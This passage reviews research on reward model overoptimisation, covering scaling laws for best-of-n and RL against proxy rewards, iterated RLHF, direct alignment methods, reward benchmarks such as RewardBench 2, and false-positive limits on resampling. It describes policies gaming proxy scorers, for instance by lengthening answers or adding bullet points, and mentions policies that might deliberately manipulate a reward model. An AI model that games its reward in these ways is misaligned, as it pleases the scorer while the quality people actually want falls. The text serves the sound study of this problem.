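Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Fitting either law requires gold scores at several levels of optimisation, so a developer who has only proxy scores can't use the laws to find where the gold score peaks.

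### What delays the fall

With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and began to fall later. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a minimum of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained almost nothing. New comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes lowered the loss to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The minimum was about the same for larger proxies, although Gao and colleagues note that this conflicts with other internal results and may be peculiar to their setup.

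They also expected two proxies with equal validation loss to be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. If it holds, a held-out test is informative when the proxies being compared have the same architecture and source of labels.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation. The divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both policies, so the larger one didn't overoptimise more. The comparison covers only two policy sizes.

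At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model only by limiting how far the policy moves, and the developer still has to know how far it can safely move.

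Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of against divergence, which is a poor scale for comparing them. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

### Why the gold score falls

Noise unrelated to quality can explain the rise but not the fall. In the normal-noise model of the previous section, with equal variances, the gain from best-of-n is nearly linear in d, with a slope of about 0.98 between n = 100 and n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues accordingly interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the effect of noise. They attribute β mostly to failure outside the training distribution, such as the learned preference for long answers described earlier. In other experiments in the InstructGPT setting,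 they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust to unfamiliar outputs.

The attribution is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it, because they record average scores, which don't show whether the overrated outputs were unlike the training data or merely rare. The worthless output that appears once in 10,000 samples would also cause a fall, even though it comes from the original policy.

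If distribution shift is the cause, new comparisons on the current policy's outputs should help. Gao and colleagues estimate by how much. Suppose that training covers the distance d in k equal stages, that the developer retrains the reward model before each one, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds thus adds βd log k to the gain from a single stage over the same distance. Going from one round to two adds half as much as going from one to four, because log 2 is half of log 4. Retraining does not remove the loss from noise, which lowers α.

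Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 million parameters and a policy of 410 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when divergence exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence with every method they tried for combining comparisons or reward models, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The improvement tapered off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

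The diminishing gains are consistent with the logarithmic formula but don't cleanly confirm it. The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, so some of the improvement reflects having four times as much data. The formula also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy failed to recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

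### Repetitions with newer models

Aouad and colleagues, whose bound on the gain from M comparisons appeared in the previous section, measured the effect of data more precisely in a best-of-n experiment. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n up to 8,192.

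This peak gain grew approximately as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy marginally better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Returns diminish quickly under both curves. On the √(log M) curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

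Aouad and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons per prompt at 300, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They also simulated reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by reweighting the 8,192 responses, and the same curve fitted well. They did not train a policy, and a trained policy might have found outputs that were not in any sample.

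Researchers also use the design to compare ways of training reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three kinds of proxy using best-of-n up to n = 405 and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The outputs chosen by the standard Bradley–Terry proxy had the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025) tests its own type of proxy on 300 prompts unlike the training data, with a 27-billion-parameter gold model, and reports that the gold score rose steadily across the whole range of n. The gold score therefore does not always fall within the range an experiment covers, although it could still peak at a larger n.

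### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on the comparisons directly. They use the closed form of the KL-penalised optimum in reverse, writing each output's score in terms of how much more probable the output has become:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β is again the KL penalty coefficient. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Minimising the loss then trains the policy directly, and the logarithm serves as an implicit reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Two variants, IPO and SLiC, apply other loss functions to the same difference.

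Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three direct alignment algorithms on Reddit summaries, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged whether each policy's summaries were better than those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. In runs with weaker constraints (smaller β), the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after training on a quarter of the data and then declined.

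The 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimized almost at once, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which policy size made no difference to overoptimization. In direct methods one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

The reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not determine the exact formula.

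These methods never sample from the policy during training, so the usual explanation for the fall, that an optimiser finds outputs which a fixed scorer overrates, doesn't apply. Rafailov and colleagues argue instead that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose the original policy gives two responses equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between them with opposite labels. The loss is lowest when the two remain equally likely, whatever the probability of a third response that appears in no comparison. A policy that almost always writes the third response therefore fits the data as well as one that never does. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

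Length was only one cause of overoptimization. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made the decline worse.

### Generative reward models in the same design

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the design to creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to decide which story was better. The gold model then labelled pairs for generative proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The policy was trained with an online form of DPO, in which it wrote new pairs of stories throughout training and the proxy picked the better one.

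On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only proxies of the same size. But policies trained with the verdict-only proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Within one training run, a reasoning proxy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore poorly predicted which proxy would train the better policy. The two kinds of proxy also differed in training method, so the reasoning may not explain the difference between them.

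Larger proxies generally helped, including those larger than the policy. Under reasoning proxies, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues located their peaks by divergence rather than by training step, so the two results may be compatible.

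### The gold model as a stand-in for people

A gold model is itself a reward model, with all the weaknesses the experiments are meant to study. The 8-billion-parameter gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs, and the one Raychev and colleagues used matched 79% of the vote-based labels. These rates are respectable, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another slightly less often. But they were measured on ordinary pairs, and the experiments rely on the gold model's scores for heavily optimised outputs, which may be as unfamiliar to it as to the proxy. In the riddle example, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge".

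Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy are harder to detect. If both overrate long answers, optimisation lengthens the answers and raises both scores, while a human reader would see quality fall. Shared errors therefore make overoptimisation look milder than it is. They are likely when the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, and even more likely when both models come from the same family, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

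These experiments can also err in the opposite direction. A gold model has quirks of its own, and when a proxy fails to learn them, the difference shows up as lost quality even if people would not notice it.

Raychev and colleagues ran a rare check with a second judge. Their gold model gives only verdicts, so it may favour policies trained by proxies of the same kind. They had a different model, also from the Qwen family and with 235 billion parameters, compare the best outputs from two of the matched settings. The gold ratings imply that the verdict-only side should win about 75% of these comparisons, but it won 42 of 80, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%). Although they call the check inconclusive about which kind of proxy is better, it suggests that much of the measured advantage was specific to the gold model.

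The rise and fall is unlikely to be an artefact of using gold models. Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human labellers, and Rafailov and colleagues saw it with a judge that had not supplied the training labels. The position of the peak is less certain, because α and β depend on how the gold model's errors relate to the proxy's, and human judgement may relate to the proxy's errors differently. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for policies that can.

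## Accuracy on fixed test sets and what it predicts

The gold-model experiments need a policy, an optimiser and many new outputs for every reward model. Most published figures on reward models come from a test that takes less compute. Researchers collect prompts and outputs, label which outputs are better, and count how often a reward model's scores agree with the labels. A reward model with 8 billion parameters can complete such a benchmark in under ten minutes. The outputs exist before anyone optimises against the reward model, so the test measures accuracy only at the start of optimisation.

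### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right output and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest. A model that assigned scores at random would pass 25% of the time.

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** The wrong outputs contain factual errors, some of which a language model inserted on instruction. Two language models had to agree on the labels.
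- **Precise instruction following (160).** The prompt includes a constraint such as avoiding the letter u, and a program checks whether each output obeys it.
- **Math (183).** The questions run from school to university level. A majority vote among sampled answers supplied the labels, and the researchers then checked every case by hand.
- **Safety (450).** Written rubrics determine whether the right response to a risky request is to help or to refuse.
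- **Focus (495).** The wrong outputs answer a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Ties (102).** The questions have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores and isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs. A reward model that ranks the right output above a wrong one 90% of the time will pass between 70% of the four-way tests, if its errors all fall on different prompts, and 90%, if they all fall on the same ones.

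The highest average in the paper is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to judge outputs, reaches 79.5%. The Skywork model scores near the maximum in safety (96.7%) and focus (98.4%). Its weakest domain is precise instruction following, at 66.3%, and 14 of the 21 leading models score below 50% there. All four outputs for a prompt in this domain come from the same language model, so they're similar in general quality, and a scorer has to check whether each one meets the prompt's constraint, which a short program can do reliably. The domain has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and small differences between models there mean little.

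*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer models, but on pairs and without the Ties domain. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scores highest at 93.4%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 93.1% when it reasons before judging. A score of 93.4% on pairs corresponds to between 80% and 93% on four-way tests. The Skywork model's four-way score, without Ties and with every prompt counted equally, is about 89%. This is within that range, so the pairwise scores don't show whether the newer models have overtaken it.

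Public benchmarks also become less informative as developers tune their models to them. The first RewardBench drew its prompts from existing evaluations, and reward models score about 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2. Much of that drop could come from the harder format. But scores on the two benchmarks also correlate less strongly for other developers' reward models than for those that Malik and colleagues trained. They take this as a possible sign that the other developers tuned their models to the older benchmark.

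### Accuracy away from the training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how changing the inputs affects accuracy. They tested one small reward model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, which were also part of its training distribution, then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated posts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both. Since guessing gives 50%, translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance, and translating the posts removed 9%. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from the translation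 test.

In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words at increasing rates. Changes to the summaries again did more harm than changes to the posts. Even completely random posts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judges a summary largely without reference to the text it summarises. Optimisation changes the responses but not the prompts, so it acts on the inputs to which this model was more sensitive.

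The model's confidence was a poor indicator of mild shifts. The preference probabilities implied by its scores differed from its accuracy by an average of 14.5 percentage points in English and 20.0 with translated summaries. When the researchers changed a few words of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the summaries were close to nonsense.

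These results come from one small model. Machine translation may have blurred real differences between summaries, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. Translation also causes a different kind of shift from the one optimisation causes.

Testing reward models on replies from a different policy is closer to how they are used. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, tested ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful replies, then on new pairs written by Llama 2 7B Chat and judged by GPT-4. RAFT-3B, which was trained specifically for the public dataset, had the highest accuracy on that dataset's test set, 83.3%, so a developer relying on that test would have picked it. On the new pairs it scored 42.8%, worse than guessing and second to last. Starling 7B rose from 70.6% to 77.4%. The judge changed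 along with the policy, so the figures don't isolate the effect of new outputs. Chen and colleagues also suspect that test examples had leaked into RAFT-3B's training.

The implicit reward models that direct preference optimization produces may be even more fragile. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which these models lost up to 7% in accuracy when a different policy wrote the responses, and generalised worse than separately trained reward models.

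Harder problems lower accuracy too. Liu and colleagues asked general language models to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 96.5% on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, to 84.5% on the harder OlympiadBench, and that of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode fell from 90.7% to 67.0%. Nobody had trained these models as scorers on the easier set, so the drop probably reflects difficulty more than unfamiliarity. Models that solved more problems were usually better judges, but GPT-4o was slightly better than Qwen3-8B at judging the OlympiadBench solutions, even though it solved only 13% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and Qwen3-8B solved 77%. A good scorer is most useful on problems that the policy seldom solves, but a scorer similar in ability to the policy is likely to be least accurate there.

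Accuracy also depends on whose preferences supply the labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers, written by a language model, that differ mainly in whether they suit a particular user. Human annotators rated both answers highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but on a five-point scale for fit with the user's wishes, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 picked the preferred answer in 67% to 72% of pairs, depending on the topic, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so in 72% to 76%. The models saw the question but not the user's history, so much of the shortfall reflects missing information rather than poor judgement. An ordinary reward model also lacks this information whenever the right answer depends on who is asking.

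### Best-of-n results and policy training

To be useful, a reward model's benchmark accuracy should predict how well the model performs in use. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-n selection with 113 reward models. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 outputs for each prompt in seven evaluations covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each reward model then chose one output per prompt. The reward models' average results on the seven evaluations had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

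This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but it comes from favourable conditions. The 113 reward models differ widely in quality, which raises the correlation but doesn't help a developer choose between two good models. Best-of-16 is also light optimisation, at most 1.8 nats from the original policy. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones produced so many correct outputs that the choice of reward model mattered little. Liu and colleagues cite a study of other benchmarks, in which scores on pairwise tests such as the first RewardBench had rank correlations of only −0.4 to 0.4 with best-of-n results.

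For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models. The scores in its last two columns come from different sets of evaluations, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

| Model on which the reward model was built | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
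|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

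The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 also did best at best-of-16, but PPO training against it hardly improved the policy. The best PPO policy came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage between the policy and the reward model. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and reward models built on Tulu models worked well as long as their training prompts resembled those used in PPO. All three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave poor results, and a weaker KL penalty didn't help. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model, so they differ only in their later training.

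It is less clear why lineage matters. The problem may arise as training changes the policy, or from some property of the scores that affects training but not ranking. A Llama-based reward model's unfamiliarity with Tulu's outputs is a less likely cause, because the outputs in the best-of-16 test also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the Llama-based reward models ranked them better than any other reward models did. The evidence for the lineage effect also comes from a single mismatched family, because the experiment used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer.

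Among the nine well-matched reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7, accuracy made almost no difference. All nine policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a reward model whose policy collapsed late in training could look as good as one whose policy didn't. The results therefore show how well a policy can perform with a given reward model if the developer knows when to stop training.

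### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. The models scored 74.1% and 74.7% on a benchmark of pairs, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the third. The researchers trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each model with identical settings, and the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average on eight evaluations rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the policy's performance collapsed, so stopping that run early would have been essential.

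To explain the difference, the researchers examined the assessments that the two models write before their verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same deciding factor. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but it does so because of the reply's bullet points. When RRM-32B gave the right verdict on RewardBench 2, its explanation failed this check 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. On the two other benchmarks the failure rates were about 60% and just under 40%. A policy trained against a reward model that favors bullet points can earn reward by adding them.

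Across the reward models in the study, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of policy training. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of models and are heavily influenced by the collapse under RRM-32B. The results that Lai and colleagues tabulate for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Verdict accuracy is therefore a fair guide within a family of similar reward models. It failed for RRM-32B, the only model from outside that family, and developers choosing among published reward models are usually comparing models that don't belong to one family.

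The check is limited because Gemini 3 Pro both writes the reference explanations and judges whether a model's explanation matches them, and it gets by far the best results when it is itself tested. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached the verdict. Still, the check was useful in training. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on the first benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with a faulty explanation from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the model was rewarded only for a correct verdict with a matching explanation, accuracy reached 76.3% and the faulty share fell to 29.2%. Policies trained against this second version averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for those trained against the first.

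### Accurate scores that lie too close together

Accuracy and best-of-n selection depend only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) analyses the consequences. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the speed and success of training can depend heavily on reward variance, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's outputs. An accurate reward model with low variance can train a policy less effectively than a less accurate one.

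A simple case shows why. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter for each output, which raises or lowers that output's probability relative to the others. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the parameter for output y is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average score. If training follows this gradient, the expected score rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients:

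Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − r̄)² ≤ Σ π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)² = variance of the scores

When the variance is close to zero, the expected score can hardly move, however well the reward model orders the outputs.

With only two outputs, a good one with probability p and a bad one, the log odds of the good output grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p) times the gap between their scores. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 takes 50 times as long as one that scores them 1 and 0 to make the same change in the policy, even though both are 100% accurate. The rate also depends on p, so learning starts out 250 times more slowly if the policy produces the good output once in 1,000 attempts than if it produces it half the time. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, and a test set that leaves out the policy can't measure it.

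This could help explain how a reward model can do well at best-of-16 and then fail to improve the same policy through PPO, but Malik and colleagues don't test that explanation. Developers can also increase low variance by rescaling the scores. Multiplying them all by 50 would restore the speed in the two-output example. Rescaling them separately for each prompt, however, also magnifies noise on prompts where all the outputs are equally good. High variance has no value by itself, since the policy would learn nothing useful from widely scattered random scores.

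### Looking only at the top-scored outputs

Average accuracy counts a mistake between two mediocre outputs as heavily as a mistake about the best one. Optimisation depends mostly on the outputs with the highest scores, so Chen and colleagues propose a measure that considers only those. They call it RETA, for "reliable at η", where η (eta) is the share of outputs to keep:

RETA(η) = average over prompts of [mean quality of the top-scored share η ÷ mean quality of all outputs]

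A value of 1 means the reward model selects no better than chance. Llama 2 7B Chat generated 256 outputs for each of 100 prompts, and GPT-4 rated the quality of each one. The ratings cost about $200, and anyone can reuse them to test another reward model without new labels.

With η set to a quarter, the best reward model, Starling 7B, scored 1.063. Selecting outputs by GPT-4's own ratings would score 1.184, so Starling achieved about a third of the possible gain. RAFT-3B, the leader on the public test set, scored 1.036, or about a fifth of the possible gain. GPT-4 also compared each model's selected outputs with its own answers to the same prompts. Starling's selections won 32.9% of these comparisons and RAFT-3B's won 27.3%. This comparison isn't an independent check, because GPT-4 also supplied the quality ratings.

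The measure is most informative when computed at several values of η. As η shrinks, a good reward model should select better and better outputs. For three of the ten models, the quality of the selected outputs began to fall as η approached zero, which shows overoptimization on stored outputs. The ranking of the models also changed with η. A reward model with 0.3 billion parameters beat Starling when each kept more than a third of the outputs, but fell behind when selection was stricter. The better choice therefore depends on how strongly the developer intends to optimize.

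Chen and colleagues average over many outputs because the result for a single selected output is unstable. In their tests, the second-highest-scoring output gave noticeably different results from the highest. Averaging makes the measure steadier but less sensitive to a rare, badly overrated output. If one of the 64 outputs in the top quarter is worthless and has the highest score, the average quality falls by less than 2%, while best-of-256 returns the worthless output. A small η would reveal the fault, but the estimates are noisiest when η is small. Keeping the top quarter moves a policy only 1.4 nats from its starting point, and even selecting the best of 256 outputs does not test the much greater distances that reinforcement learning can reach. The researchers leave to later work whether RETA predicts the results of policy training.

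Fixed tests are most useful for rejecting reward models. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models with benchmark scores of 42 or less produced the three worst policies among those built on Tulu, and the lowest-scoring one left its policy much worse than it was before training. If a reward model can't identify the best of several ordinary outputs, developers have no reason to trust its scores for unusual ones. A high benchmark score is weaker evidence for a reward model, because the outcome also depends on the policy, the spread of the scores the reward model assigns, and outputs the policy hasn't yet produced.

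## Best-of-n on problems with known answers

Mathematics problems with answer keys and programming tasks with tests let researchers mark every sample right or wrong without a gold model or human judge. They can then plot true accuracy against n. When best-of-n fails on a problem, they can also check whether the samples included a correct solution that the reward model scored below a wrong one.

### Coverage and selection

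Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the n samples is correct. Its expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all problems, where p is the policy's chance of solving each one in a single attempt. Write sₙ for the share of covered problems on which the reward model picks a correct sample. Then

best-of-n accuracy = coverage × sₙ

The reward model is the bottleneck when coverage keeps rising with n but accuracy doesn't. When coverage is low and accuracy stays close to it, even a perfect reward model could add very little, so the bottleneck is the policy.

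*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how far accuracy drops below coverage as the scorer gets worse. A policy with about a billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time, and best-of-32 with a perfect scorer reached 77.2%, which equals coverage. Flipping 10% of the scorer's verdicts at random lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. These two scorers achieved 57% and 14% of the possible improvement over a single sample. A scorer that checked only the format of the solution reached 21.3%, no better than choosing at random.

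### Results from 2021 and 2024

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and an early version of this method. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and used these solutions to train a second GPT-3 model as an outcome reward model. When both models had 6 billion parameters, best-of-100 slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

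Accuracy rose with n up to about 400 samples and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the reward model scores highly. Letting several top-scored solutions vote on the final answer helped, presumably because the others can outvote a single overrated one. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. A large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model, so the researchers suspected that the reward model often relied on coarse heuristics.

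Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the coverage of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct. The extra samples added about 20 problems to coverage but only about one to the problems answered correctly, and sₙ fell from 49% to 42%. By the definition above, the reward model, ArmoRM, was the bottleneck. It scored highly on the reasoning part of the first RewardBench, but accuracy on that fixed test set hadn't made it good at finding rare correct solutions.

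A policy can guess a correct answer, and a reward model that judges reasoning would be right to reject such a solution. To check for guessing, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in 96. On problems that the policy solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four were for a single problem with a wrong answer key. They made no such check on MATH, where guessing may matter more. Pythia-160M, a very small model, had a coverage of 0.27% on MATH with one sample and 57% with 10,000, and many of those correct answers were probably guesses. Selection by even an excellent judge of reasoning might therefore score below coverage, which counts any correct final answer.

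Reward models have since improved, and researchers have learned to combine them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that the best combinations of weak scorers beat majority voting by 15.0% on average. A developer who has to choose a combination without knowing which is best may gain less.

For code, tests can replace the reward model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, as judged by each project's own tests. But tests are sometimes wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

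### The false-positive ceiling

A developer who has a scorer that accepts or rejects outputs can keep sampling until it accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false positives, wrong outputs that the scorer accepts, put a ceiling on the accuracy of this procedure. Let p be the share of the policy's samples that are correct, t the probability that the scorer accepts a correct sample, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On each draw, the scorer accepts a correct sample with probability pt and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it rejects the sample, and the next draw starts from the same position. The accuracy of the accepted output is therefore

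accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. With t = 1 and f = 5%, accuracy is 69% if p = 10% and 17% if p = 1%, however many samples the developer draws. Rewriting the formula in terms of odds shows why:

odds that the accepted output is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

A sample's acceptance by the scorer multiplies the odds that it is correct by t/f, which is 20 in this example, and drawing more samples doesn't raise those odds further. For 90% of accepted samples to be correct when p = 1%, a scorer with t = 1 could accept only about one in 900 wrong samples.

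The ceiling matters little when n is small. If the developer stops after n draws, the probability of having accepted a correct output is

[pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)] × [1 − (1 − pt − (1 − p)f)ⁿ]

With p = 1%, t = 1 and f = 5%, the success rate is 7.7% for n = 10, not far below the coverage of 9.6%. For n = 100, it is 16.8%, while the coverage is 63%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most n times the average f, so a scorer with few false positives performs almost as well as one with none until n becomes large.

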